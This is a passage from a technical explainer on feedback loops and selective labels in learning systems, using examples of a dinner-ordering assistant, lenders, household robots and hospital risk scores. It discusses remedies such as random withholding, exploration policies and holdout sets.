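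The paper measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how similar the two groups' acceptance rates are. Acceptance rates don't depend on outcomes, so missing outcomes affect only the accuracy measure. Without restricting how outcomes went missing, the paper gives a test of whether an existing algorithm could be on the frontier for at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If the algorithm fails, the paper constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. These results are theoretical and come from an October 2026 draft, with applications to real data still to come.

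### An assistant with only one user

Contraction needs a second decision-maker, and an assistant that serves one person has none. Its earlier versions are a poor substitute. They may differ in leniency as two judges do, for example if January's version waited on half of weekdays and March's on a tenth. But nobody assigned evenings to them at random, and by March the user may have changed jobs or grown used to dinner arriving. Another household's assistant is also a poor substitute, because it makes decisions for different people.

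Developers could use the evenings when January's version waited to work out how many requests would remain if a new rule ordered dinner on some of those evenings. But even a proper comparison wouldn't show how many of the extra dinners the user would cancel.

Heckman's correction needs something that affects whether the assistant orders but is unrelated to whether the user wants dinner. A technical fault might qualify if the user can still ask for dinner, which rules out a crash of the whole app. Suppose the automatic ordering service fails on 12 weekdays, and the user asks for dinner on 10 of them. That suggests a weekday rate of 83%, with a typical error of about 12 points. This estimate doesn't assume a normal distribution, because the assistant didn't choose when to wait. A storm that keeps couriers at home is a bad candidate, because people may want delivery more when it rains.

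Worst-case limits can always be calculated, and even a wide range does not overstate what is known. Sensitivity analysis works better for an assistant's decisions than for a judge's, because software acts only on inputs that its developers could log or limit, while nobody can list everything a judge noticed or restrict how much it swayed her. In the microphone example, storing a yes-or-no flag for sighing would be enough, without any audio. The log would then show 24 requests on 24 evenings with sighing and none on 36 evenings without, and reweighting within each group gives the correct 480.

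If privacy rules out even the flag, developers can limit how much a sigh changes the assistant's decisions. Suppose the assistant orders with probability 93% after hearing a sigh and 87% otherwise, which keeps $\Gamma$ just below 2. Over 600 weekdays it would wait about 49 times and get about 34 requests. The range for $\Gamma = 2$ is then 53% to 80%, with the true rate at its upper edge. The software enforces this limit on $\Gamma$, so nobody has to guess it. However, the assistant makes less use of what it hears, so it orders more dinners that nobody wants.

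A cap on the software doesn't cover choices the user makes. Suppose the user switches off automatic ordering whenever they have a restaurant booked. The assistant then waits on evenings when the user is unlikely to want dinner, and neither the software's log nor its cap accounts for the reason. The developers must again guess $\Gamma$, much like a researcher studying judges.

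## Retraining on data the agent has shaped

Suppose a new dinner assistant waits to be asked every evening for its first four weeks, and the user happens to have guests on several of the weekends. The user asks for dinner on five of the eight weekend days, though in the long run they would ask on only 30%. The assistant estimates a rate of 63%, above its threshold of one half, so it starts ordering every weekend without waiting. It then never sees whether the user would have asked, so its only evidence about weekend requests comes from those eight days, however often its developers retrain it.

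The error lasts because the model's decisions determine what goes into the log, and the next model is trained on that log. Only cancellations could now reveal the error.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out what happens when developers keep retraining a model whose predictions are *performative*, meaning that they change the outcomes they predict. Let $\theta$ be the model's adjustable numbers, $D(\theta)$ the data that arise while that model is in use, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ the model's loss, or error, on a record $Z$. In *repeated risk minimization*, developers put a model into use, collect the resulting data and switch to whichever model fits those data best:

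$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is *performatively stable* if this step returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining approaches a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, $\gamma$ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that factor is one half, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold. The hospital whose extra help removed half a point of risk for every point predicted fits this case. The hospital that sent nurses only above a cutoff does not, because a tiny difference in a score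 near the cutoff changes the outcome completely. If any of the theorem's conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

A stable model may not have the lowest error in use. In an example from the same paper, a coin's chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% would raise the true chance to only 77%, but its average squared error would be slightly lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because the coin would be more predictable. An assistant that developers score on prediction error alone would similarly score better by making its user more predictable, whether or not the user benefits.

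The condition on $\varepsilon$ seems to restrict the theory to models with little influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can also work when the influence is strong. Suppose the average time people spend watching a video is

$$\alpha f^* + \beta f,$$

where $f^*$ is the video's quality and $f$ is the platform's prediction, which affects how prominently the video appears. (This $\beta$ measures the model's influence and is unrelated to the one above.) Retraining replaces $f$ with this average. If quality contributes 10% and the prediction 90%, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, and after 22 rounds about a tenth of the original error is left. If $\beta$ is 1 or more, developers have to penalize large predictions or rescale them after each round. Retraining then recovers the right ranking of videos but not the right watch times.

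Hardt's result requires every kind of case to stay in the data. The dinner assistant fails this requirement once it orders every weekend, because the log no longer includes weekends when it waited for a request. Its developers might not notice. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual practice of stopping retraining when updates to the model become very small. An assistant that gets no new evidence about weekend requests would pass that test.

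### A lender that learns only from its own loans

Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, prove that a lender that retrains on its own loans may never correct a mistaken refusal. For example, suppose a loan is worth making if the chance of repayment is at least 80%, and applicants of some kind repay 82% of the time. If the lender makes 25 trial loans to them, there is about a 29% chance that fewer than 20 are repaid. Its estimate then falls below 80%, and it stops lending to this group. If the lender can't learn about these applicants from other borrowers' records, the estimate never changes, and the lender loses a little on every good applicant it turns away.

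The opposite mistake corrects itself. If the group repays only 78% of the time but does unusually well in the trial, the lender keeps lending, more borrowers default, and the estimate comes down.

Retraining can also produce a model much worse than the original. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show this with an example in which a lender's decisions have no effect on anyone's behavior. Every applicant would repay, and 90% have the feature $x=-1$ while the other 10% have $x=1$. The model has one parameter, $\theta$, which can range from 0 to $B$. It predicts repayment with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$, and the lender accepts anyone whose score $\theta x$ is at least zero.

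A higher $\theta$ raises the prediction for the 10% and lowers it for the 90%. With complete data, the average loss is

$$0.9\,\log(1+e^{\theta}) + 0.1\,\log(1+e^{-\theta}),$$

which is lowest at $\theta=0$. The model then predicts 50% for everyone, and the lender accepts them all. But a lender that starts with any positive $\theta$ accepts only the 10%. On their loans alone, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-\theta})$, which keeps falling as $\theta$ rises, so a single round of retraining moves $\theta$ all the way to $B$. No model in the permitted range is farther from the right one, and later rounds leave it there.

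If $B$ is 5, the retrained model gives the accepted applicants a 99.3% chance of repaying and the rejected ones 0.7%. Its average loss is 0.007 on the loans the lender can see and about 4.5 over all applicants, compared with 0.69 for the right model. The example is deliberately extreme. The model has only one number to adjust, so it cannot predict that both groups will repay. A more flexible model might avoid this, but the lender could not tell from the accepted loans whether it had.

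### Retraining for the worst case

The remedy that Valdrighi and colleagues propose uses the features of rejected applicants, which the lender does have. Suppose it knows that a rejected applicant's chance of repaying is between $l$ and $u$, even if those limits are just 0 and 1. Let $\ell_0$ be the model's loss if the applicant would default, and $\Delta$ the amount by which the loss changes if they would repay. The expected loss is $\ell_0 + a\Delta$, where $a$ is the true chance of repayment. This is a straight line in $a$, so the worst case is always at $l$ or $u$. The method replaces the unknown loss with a smooth formula that lies somewhat above both:

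$$\ell_0 + \log\!\left(e^{\,l\Delta} + e^{\,u\Delta}\right).$$

Accepted applicants keep their ordinary loss. In the two-group example, a lender that knows nothing about the rejected applicants would now move to $\theta \approx 0.105$ instead of 5. That is close to the right model, but the lender would still turn away the 90%, because their score is just below zero. If the lender knew that at least one in nine of them would repay, the method would return $\theta = 0$, and it would accept everyone.

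The general guarantee also concerns the model rather than the decisions. Suppose each round of the method produces a model within a distance $\kappa$ of the one complete data would have produced, and each round with complete data would multiply the distance to the stable model by at most $\eta < 1$. Then the worst-case models eventually stay within $\kappa/(1-\eta)$ of the stable one. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, that distance is 0.2. The proof doesn't show that the models stop moving within that distance. $\kappa$ gets smaller when the lender rejects fewer people or knows more about those it rejects.

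Valdrighi and colleagues narrow the limits by assuming that similar applicants repay at similar rates. If people with a credit score of 60 repay 70% of the time, and the rate changes by at most one percentage point per point of score, then people with a score of 50 must repay between 60% and 80% of the time.

They tested the method in a simulation based on American credit-score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. After each round, scores rose for applicants who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the others, and the changes were larger for people the model had rated highly. The lender was also penalized for giving Black and white applicants different average scores. By the end, the limits for rejected applicants averaged 16% and 24%, and the method's loss closely matched that of a lender that could see every outcome.

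Training on accepted loans alone did worse, and adding loans from the two previous rounds hardly helped, because a similar threshold had selected those too. A doubly robust estimator diverged, as might be expected when a fixed threshold leaves no overlap between accepted and rejected applicants. The provisional-label method that Chang and Wiens developed for untested patients did better. In two versions with stronger feedback, it matched the loss of the lender that saw everything, although its model was farther from the stable one.

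The worst-case method needs a limit on how quickly repayment can change from one applicant to the next. The lender's accepted loans can't supply this limit, since two repayment patterns may agree for everyone the lender accepts and differ for everyone it refuses. The main experiment gave the method the correct value, 0.15. When the researchers estimated it from 2,000 applicants accepted at random, they got 0.287. The model's distance from the stable model then rose from 0.212 to 0.363, but its loss increased by only 0.001.

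### A robot that moves things before anyone asks

A loan has an outcome only if the lender approves it, but a household robot changes the home whenever it acts, and the people who live there respond. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) studied robots that watch a person's routine and move objects before the person needs them, such as taking a bowl from the cupboard to the table before breakfast. Researchers had usually tested such robots on fixed recordings of people's behavior, so the person did the same thing whatever the robot did. Patel and Chernova instead let the robots act in three simulated households over several weeks.

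The researchers used two kinds of simulated user. The scripted user follows a recorded routine, skips any move the robot has already made, and fetches objects from wherever the robot left them. The adaptive user has the same routine, but a language model (the older GPT-4o mini) chooses how to respond when the robot does something unexpected. This user can leave the object where the robot put it, put it back, or take it straight to where the user will need it next. Every five days, the researchers retrained each robot on all the data so far, including the user's moves and the robot's own.

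The *F1 score* in the table combines the proportion of the robot's moves that were useful with the proportion of the user's moves that the robot made unnecessary. A perfect robot would score 1. The last column shows how much work the robot saved, after subtracting the moves the user made to undo its mistakes.

| Robot | F1, fixed recordings | F1, scripted user | F1, adaptive user | Net moves saved, adaptive user |
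|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.264 | 0.216 | 2.1% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.296 | 0.002 | −159.9% |
| GAP | – | 0.452 | 0.388 | 17.7% |
| Oracle | – | 0.651 | 0.617 | 44.4% |

SLaTe-PRO and STREAK are existing methods that predict a person's next moves and carry them out. With STREAK in the house, the adaptive user made about 2.6 times as many moves as they would have alone, even though the researchers had limited STREAK to two actions at a time. The scripted user never puts anything back, so a robot that misplaces an object nobody needs loses no points. This probably explains part of the difference between STREAK's two scores.

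GAP, Patel and Chernova's own method, groups moves into goals such as making breakfast, learns the usual steps for each, and predicts which goal comes next. It also tracks how often the user builds on each kind of placement instead of undoing it, and holds back for a while after a rejection. With the adaptive user, 62% of GAP's moves toward goals already under way were right, compared with 53% for goals the user hadn't started. Even the oracle, which knows every future move, can't help when several moves come at once, because it acts only one time step ahead.

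The researchers also give a formal argument for why mistakes accumulate. Each mistake leaves the home looking less like the robot's training data, which makes the next one more likely. If a robot errs 10% of the time at first, and each mistake raises that rate by one percentage point, it will be wrong at every step after 90 mistakes, which takes about 235 steps on average. This assumes the effects of a mistake never wear off, but a user who tidies up would slow the decline.

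#### How much of the decline comes from retraining

These scores reflect changes to the home as well as missing signals. When the robot puts out the bowl, the user skips that step, so the log lacks a move the user would have made. The robot also leaves objects in places they had never been before, and it has to act in that altered home whatever data it trained on.

A further experiment with the scripted user partly separates these effects. The robot only watched until the last five days, so its training data contained none of its own actions. SLaTe-PRO then scored 0.345, which was 0.289 lower than on the fixed recordings. Retraining on data it had shaped lowered the score by a further 0.081. GAP scored 0.496 without such data and 0.452 with it. STREAK's score rose from 0.009 to 0.296, perhaps because its learning method handles changing data well. These comparisons are rough, because there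 were only three households and the two older methods' scores varied widely between them. They do suggest that acting in a home it had changed lowered SLaTe-PRO's score more than learning from that home did.

Even the smaller drop has several causes. The shaped data lack the moves that the robot made unnecessary, but they also contain the robot's errors and the user's corrections. The simulation can generate the moves the user would have made alone, so restoring only the missing moves to the training data would isolate their effect.

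Patel and Chernova tried to break the loop by discarding the actions that the scripted user rejected, so that the robot wouldn't learn to repeat them, but this made performance worse. Net moves saved fell by 14.3 percentage points, and the share of the user's moves that the robot disrupted rose by 19.1 points. They suggest that without the rejected actions, the training data looked even less like the home in which the robot had to work. For example, if the log leaves out that the robot put the laptop on the sofa, the user's trip to fetch it from there makes no sense.

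This seems to conflict with the customer-service and shopping tests by Kongsilp. Across 97 simulated runs of the shopping test, models ended up worse when more of their training examples were failures, with a rank correlation of −0.81. But those models learned by imitating their examples, including any failures left among them. A robot's log also records where things are. The two results are compatible if a system keeps rejected actions in its history, marked as rejected, but doesn't imitate them. GAP does this with its record of which placements users undo.

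All of this depends on how the simulated users behave. The adaptive user is instructed to minimize its own effort, and to put an object back only if leaving it would do harm or if the user has no foreseeable use for it. Real people might put up with more misplaced objects, or switch the robot off. The simulated users also never take up new goals, whereas a person whose robot makes the toast might use the time to cook an omelet. Patel and Chernova say studies with real users are needed to check the adaptive model.

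### Mistakes that bring their own correction

The assistant that wrongly orders every weekend will stop only if enough cancellations reach its log. Suppose it retrains on the latest month and takes every signal at face value, so that an order nobody cancels counts as wanted and an evening without a request counts as unwanted. Whether it corrects a mistake then depends on the user:

| Mistake | User's habit | Dinners that seem wanted | After retraining |
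|---|---|---|---|
| Orders at weekends (30% wanted) | Cancels every unwanted dinner | 30% | Stops ordering |
| Orders at weekends (30% wanted) | Cancels a quarter of them | 82.5% | Keeps ordering |
| Waits on weekdays (80% wanted) | Always asks | 80% | Starts ordering |
| Waits on weekdays (80% wanted) | Asks half the time | 40% | Keeps waiting |

As before, $w$ is the share of dinners the user wants and $c$ the chance that they cancel an unwanted one. Let $r$ be the chance that they ask for a wanted one. With a threshold of one half, an assistant that wrongly orders dinner stops only if $c(1-w) > 0.5$, and one that wrongly waits stops only if $rw > 0.5$. The user would have to cancel more than 71% of unwanted weekend dinners to correct the first mistake, and ask on more than 62.5% of the weekdays when they want dinner to correct the second. Below those rates, the assistant keeps making the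 mistake however many times it is retrained.

The user may also stop cancelling unwanted dinners after a few cancellations make no difference. If the chance of cancelling an unwanted dinner falls from 25% to 10%, the share of weekend dinners that seem wanted rises from 82.5% to 93%, and the assistant looks more successful only because the user cancels less often.

Shao and colleagues built a review of missed chances to help into Coco, the desktop assistant, which turns some silent errors into visible ones. If the review wrongly marks a silence as a mistake, Coco becomes more likely to step in on similar occasions, and the user can then reject the help.

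Some evidence arrives whatever the system does, but there may not be enough of it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that sends police to places where it predicts crime. Officers discover crimes where they patrol, those records raise the prediction, and the software sends them back to the same neighborhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Residents also report crimes on their own, which weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. A user who complains on Sunday about the whole weekend's dinners provides the same kind of evidence as those residents.

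Hardt calculates how much independent evidence is enough for language models that train partly on their own output. If all the new data come from the previous model, the next model is the same, errors included. If a tenth of each round's data is fresh and developers discard the old data, the error halves in about seven rounds. But if they keep everything the models have produced and add new data in the same proportions, halving the error eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. An assistant that records every uncancelled dinner as wanted builds up the same kind of archive.

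## Withholding the action at random to detect and correct the bias

On weekdays, the assistant with a microphone ordered dinner on 540 evenings and waited on 60, and it got requests on 24 (40%) of the evenings when it waited. Suppose one user would also have asked on 40% of the evenings when it ordered, or 216, so that requests are missing at random. Suppose another user would have asked on 456 of those evenings, because the assistant ordered when it heard sighing. The first user wants dinner on 240 weekdays and the second on 480, but their logs can be identical. Even the number of cancellations can match, since 21 could be a quarter of the second user's 84 unwanted dinners or about one in fifteen of the first user's 324.

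An analyst can do this with any log by assuming that, on evenings when the assistant ordered, the user would have asked as often as on similar evenings when it waited. No request was possible on the evenings when it ordered, so no test of the log alone can reject the assumption that requests are missing at random, and a log consistent with that assumption isn't evidence for it. If an assistant decides by lottery whether to order, the assumption holds by design, and its developers don't have to test it.

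*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about hospitals. Once doctors act on a risk score, the hospital sees only the risk that remains afterward, which could have resulted from different levels of untreated risk. Treatment records may not show which level it was, because it is hard to tell how much the score influenced a doctor's decision.

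### Warning signs

A falling request rate is one pattern in a log that should still worry developers. Total requests fall as an assistant orders dinner more often, so it is more useful to track the share of evenings when the user asks for dinner, counting only evenings when the assistant waits. If that share drops from 80% to 50%, the user may have come to expect dinner to arrive, or may have started a diet.

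A jump in inferred preference at the action threshold is more informative. Suppose the assistant scores each evening and orders dinner when the score is above 50%. The user should want dinner about equally often on evenings that score 49% and 51%. But the developers infer preference from requests below the threshold and from the absence of cancellations above it. If the user wants dinner on half of these evenings, always asks for it when the assistant hasn't ordered, and cancels a quarter of unwanted orders, the inferred preference jumps from 50% to 87.5%. The user's appetite doesn't change that sharply at the threshold, so at least one of the two measurements must be wrong.

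As before, $w$ is the share of dinners the user wants, and $r$ and $c$ are the chances that they ask for a wanted dinner and cancel an unwanted one. If they never ask for a dinner they don't want or cancel one they do, then

$$rw \;\le\; w \;\le\; 1 - c(1-w).$$

The left side is the estimate from requests, and the right side is the estimate from silence after an order. Leaving aside users who want every dinner or none, the two agree only if the user always asks when they want dinner and always cancels when they don't. A jump therefore reveals a problem but not which signal is at fault. It also provides little information about evenings far from the threshold.

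Ordinary accuracy measures are poor at detecting the bias. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) simulated lenders whose models kept refusing an entire group of applicants. In one simulation, the model's ranking score was 0.799 on the loans the lender could see but 0.679 on an unbiased sample.

### Adding noise to predictions

Developers can learn more by changing what the system does. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposes adding a little random noise to each prediction before the system uses it, then checking whether the noise affects later predictions. The noise is unrelated to anything else, so later predictions can depend on it only if the system's output affects its future input.

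Suppose a company retrains a thermostat model every month in 10,000 homes. It adds noise $\nu$ to each home's predicted chance of wanting heat at six. If the effect is linear, the company can estimate it as

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_{t+1},\, \nu_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(\nu_t)},$$

where $\hat y_{t+1}$ is next month's prediction before any new noise. A value of −0.3 would mean that each percentage point added this month lowers next month's prediction by 0.3 points. That is what one would expect if early heating removes the morning requests on which the model trains. A positive value would suggest that predictions reinforce themselves, as when an assistant counts every uncancelled dinner as wanted.

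The typical error in $\hat\beta$ is about $s/(\sigma_\nu\sqrt{n})$, where $\sigma_\nu$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $n$ is the number of homes, and $s$ is the standard deviation of next month's predictions across homes. If $s$ is 10 points and $\sigma_\nu$ is 2, the error is 0.05 with 10,000 homes and 0.79 with 40, so the method suits a company with many users better than an assistant with one. The company can reduce the error by first subtracting from each home's prediction for next month the value expected given this month's prediction, so that only the unexplained variation counts toward $s$.

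Wager and colleagues also handle nonlinear effects by fitting a smooth curve that allows for a jump at the threshold where a system may start to act. They tested this on a classifier used in a search engine, with about 100,000 historical records. They trained the classifier on half of the records and added artificial feedback to the other half, using rules under which a high prediction raised some feature in the next period. The method recovered the rough shape of this feedback, even though the rules broke its assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction. Because the researchers had planted the feedback, the pilot doesn't show whether the live search engine had any.

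A test that uses small noise can also miss a large problem. Suppose the dinner assistant predicts a 90% chance that the user wants dinner, its threshold is 50%, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. Only a draw eight standard deviations below average would stop an order, so the assistant orders every time and the test finds no feedback, even though the orders are hiding every request. If the prediction were 52%, the noise would stop about a third of orders. It would then act as a lottery over the decision itself, which the developers could run directly at any level of confidence.

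### Forty evenings without an order

*Random withholding* means waiting on a randomly chosen share of the occasions when the agent would otherwise have acted. Take the assistant that orders every evening for a user who always asks for dinner when they want it, but cancels only a quarter of unwanted orders. Now let it wait on 4% of evenings, chosen by lot. Over 1,000 evenings it orders 960 times and gets 96 cancellations, so silence still suggests that the user wants 90% of the dinners. On the 40 withheld evenings, the user asks 24 times, or 60%. The 95% interval is

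$$0.60 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{40}} \approx 0.60 \pm 0.15,$$

or about 45% to 75%. If this user really wanted dinner on 90% of evenings, the chance of 24 or fewer requests would be less than one in a million. And because a lot picked the evenings, the gap can't be due to the assistant having waited on evenings when the user was less hungry.

About a dozen withheld evenings would give the developers roughly an 80% chance of detecting an error this large. Smaller errors would take more evenings, about 85 if the true share were 80% and about 315 if it were 85%. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 370, which would take 25 years if the action were withheld on 4% of evenings. Withholding it on a fifth of evenings would produce the first 40 in under seven months. A company could get an answer sooner by pooling many users, but it would learn about its average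 user rather than this one.

The same 40 evenings help correct the rest of the log. If the user doesn't want 40% of dinners and cancels 10%, they cancel a quarter of the unwanted ones. Using the ends of the interval, that figure could be from 18% to 40%. The developers can use this rate to interpret the silence on the other 960 evenings. Because they know the probability of each decision, they can also use the weighting methods for logged decisions.

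The withheld evenings can also improve the decision rule. Of the 40 evenings, 24 should fall on weekdays and 16 at weekends. In a typical outcome, the user asks on 19 of the weekdays and five of the weekend days. The weekday rate is 79%, with an interval of 63% to 95%, so ordering first looks right on weekdays. The weekend rate is 31%, but its interval runs from 9% to 54% and just includes the threshold of one half. A sensible next step would be to withhold more often at weekends.

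All of this assumes that the user always asks for dinner when they want it. Suppose instead that they want dinner on 90% of evenings, cancel every unwanted order, and forget to ask a third of the time. The log would again show cancellations after 10% of orders and requests on 60% of withheld evenings. These results prove that the developers can't treat every uncancelled order as wanted and also treat every withheld evening without a request as one when the user didn't want dinner. Without further information about the user, the true share of evenings when they want dinner could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, before allowing for sampling error. Asking the user about the 16 withheld evenings without a request would narrow this range.

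On the withheld evenings, the user is also still accustomed to dinner arriving. To learn how often the user would ask if it always waited, the assistant would have to wait for weeks at a stretch. But 40 consecutive evenings are much weaker evidence than 40 scattered ones, since a single holiday could account for many of them.

### Tasting apples

Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of this trade-off since the early 1990s. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces it to Helmbold and colleagues, who imagined a learner in a packing plant looking at apples one at a time. The learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Fraud checks have the same structure, because a bank learns whether a transaction is genuine only by investigating it.

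In the formal version in *Apple Tasting* (2023), the learner predicts 0 or 1 for each case and sees the true label only after predicting 1. Its *regret* is how many more mistakes it makes than the best rule in some class. Learning succeeds if regret grows more slowly than the number of cases. For example, if the learner makes 100 extra mistakes in the first 10,000 cases and 1,000 in the first million, its overall rate of extra mistakes falls from 1% to 0.1%.

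One of Helmbold and colleagues' algorithms randomly tastes some of the apples it would have skipped. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) adapts it for a system that learns from an expert and from a cheaper rule of thumb. The system consults the expert when it predicts that the two will disagree. It also consults the expert at random in some other cases, which reveals some disagreements it failed to predict and would otherwise never discover. It runs these random checks separately for each action the rule of thumb can recommend, because some actions are much more common than others. A dinner assistant could likewise run separate random checks for weekdays and weekends.

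Randomness is not always necessary. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that if a learner can learn a class of rules when it sees every label and some rule in the class is always right, it can also learn that class from tasting alone, without randomizing. This result doesn't cover a user who wants dinner on 80% of weekdays, because no rule based on the kind of day is always right about that user. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies learners that choose the order in which they face the cases, but an assistant can't choose which evening comes next.

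### Lending to people the model would refuse

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows what a lender loses by never exploring. It simulates a new bank that sees applicants' credit scores but doesn't know how scores relate to repayment. The bank makes a profit if borrowers repay at least 70% of its loans. It starts by lending to applicants above some cutoff score, trains a model on those loans, and then lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 70%. With a starting cutoff of 650 or more, the resulting decisions were essentially useless, however much data the bank collected. The paper also proves that a lender whose first rule is too strict will never reach the best rule if each update accepts only people the previous rule would have accepted.

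Their remedy is to give every kind of applicant some chance of a loan. Deciding every application by coin toss would do this but would be very costly. The less costly *semi-logistic policy* accepts everyone whose score $s$ is at least zero and accepts the rest with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. An applicant who scores −1 has a 27% chance, and one who scores −3 has a 5% chance. The lender still accepts everyone it expects to repay, and most of its experimental loans go to applicants just below the cutoff.

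Kilbertus and colleagues tested this on records of offenders in Broward County, Florida, treating each case as a decision about whether to grant parole. A fixed cutoff did slightly better at first. After 100 of the 200 rounds, the exploring policies had gained more in total, even after subtracting their losses from experimenting, and their release rates for white people and others were closer together. The test assumes the records are complete and accurate, though the researchers think selective labels probably affected them too.

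The gentler policy suits an assistant less well. If "accept" means "order dinner", the assistant would experiment only by ordering on evenings when it would normally wait. It would learn how the user reacts to weekend orders, but not whether the user would ask for dinner on weekdays. To learn that, it has to hold off on ordering on evenings when it is confident the user wants dinner.

Kilbertus and colleagues mention that a fixed schedule, such as accepting every $n$th case, could replace the lottery. The choice of $n$ would matter for an assistant, because if it waited every seventh evening, it might learn only about Sundays.

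A lender can also explore less as it learns more. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) treats lending to one kind of applicant as a problem of when to stop. If later profits matter less than early ones, the best policy is to lend until the repayment rate falls below a threshold that rises as results accumulate. Suppose the lender needs 80% of loans repaid. Three repayments out of five might justify carrying on, since the group could still be a good one, but 300 out of 500 would not. The lender accepts the risk of giving up on a good group after bad luck, because further trials cost more than they are worth. If later profits matter as much as early ones, the best policies never stop lending entirely.

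*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the idea to several kinds of applicant by running a separate policy for each. In tests with a limited number of kinds, these policies needed no tuning and consistently did better than the alternatives. An assistant could similarly withhold actions often in its first months and less often later. It would have reason never to stop completely, because a user's habits can change after it has learned them.

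Any kind of exploration gives a developer better guarantees about a model's error. *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback* (2024) shows that the usual guarantees fail when outcomes are visible only after favorable decisions, and weighs the improvement from exploring against the burden of collecting the data.

### Telling people how to change the decision

*Recourse* means telling a refused applicant what they could change to be accepted, such as saving another $500. Someone who makes the change gets the loan, and the lender sees whether they repay, which it would otherwise not have learned. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* compares recourse with random acceptance in simulations where the lender's first model wrongly refuses everyone in one group. The table covers a case in which the recommended changes do make people more likely to repay.

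| Lender's safeguard | Share of the refused group later approved |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Accepts 1% of refused applicants at random, favoring the lowest predictions | 21.3% |
| Recourse | 41.6% |
| Recourse and random acceptance | 53.0% |
| No wrongful refusals to begin with | 58.6% |

Recourse also reduced repeat applications, with people reapplying an expected 1.21 times, compared with 3.59 under uniform random acceptance. But every refused applicant in the simulation followed the advice before reapplying. Real applicants may not, and some can't, because no change within their power would be enough. The paper warns that recourse could then give a lender the illusion of a safeguard.

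Random acceptance eventually reaches every group, but it can be slow. If a group makes up 1% of refused applicants and the lender accepts 1% of refusals, only one refusal in 10,000 produces a result from that group. Favoring applicants with the lowest predicted chance of repayment speeds this up when the model is badly wrong about a group. But those applicants then take on most of the experimental loans, and a default can damage their credit for years.

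A dinner assistant could offer recourse by explaining that it orders because it is a weekday and that one tap will make it wait. The requests users then made would be useful, but they would come from evenings the users chose. Someone who taps when they feel like choosing their own food is more likely than usual to request food that evening, and weighting by recorded odds cannot correct for that. The assistant would still get no requests from users who never tap.

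### Patients without a risk score

Hospitals face the same choice when they update a risk score that doctors already use. Liley and colleagues suggested leaving some patients without a score, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worked out how many. The hospital picks this *holdout set* at random. Doctors treat these patients according to normal good practice without seeing a score, and the hospital trains the next version on their outcomes. Patients who had a score but no treatment can't replace the holdout set, since doctors left many of them untreated because their scores were low.

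A small holdout set produces an inaccurate score for everyone else, while a large one leaves many people without the score's benefits. Let $N$ be the number of patients, $n$ the number in the holdout set, $k_1$ the expected harm to a patient without a score, and $k_2(n)$ the expected harm to a patient whose score comes from $n$ holdout patients. Total harm is

$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)\,(N-n).$$

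Adding patients to the holdout set always has a downside, and each addition improves the score less than the one before, so under mild conditions there is a single best size.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. Aspirin makes it less likely but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors use a score to choose who should take it. If analysts just refitted the score, it would underestimate the risk of pre-eclampsia. For a population with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the researchers estimated that the best holdout set would contain 10,271 pregnancies, or about 2.6% (90% interval 8,103 to 12,438), with 8,172 cases expected in total. A second method gave a size of 13,313 and 8,164 expected cases, so the exact size matters little near the optimum. The researchers advise erring on the large side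 because harm can grow faster when the set is too small than when it is too large.

The paper uses two estimates of the risk without a score, 2.2% and 2.35%. With these estimates, the holdout would lead to roughly 17 to 32 extra cases among the 10,271 women. All these figures are illustrative, because the researchers didn't have the original patient data and used synthetic data to estimate how quickly the score improves.

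Under typical conditions, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population, so four times as many patients would need a holdout only twice as large. The theory also predicts that, in large populations, holdout sets do better than keeping an old score or refitting it on treated patients if the true risks drift over time. The comparison assumes that doctors treat holdout patients as if the score didn't exist, but doctors who have used it for years may be able to roughly estimate a patient's score. One remedy is to have some doctors see only holdout patients.

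### Coin tosses inside an agent's run

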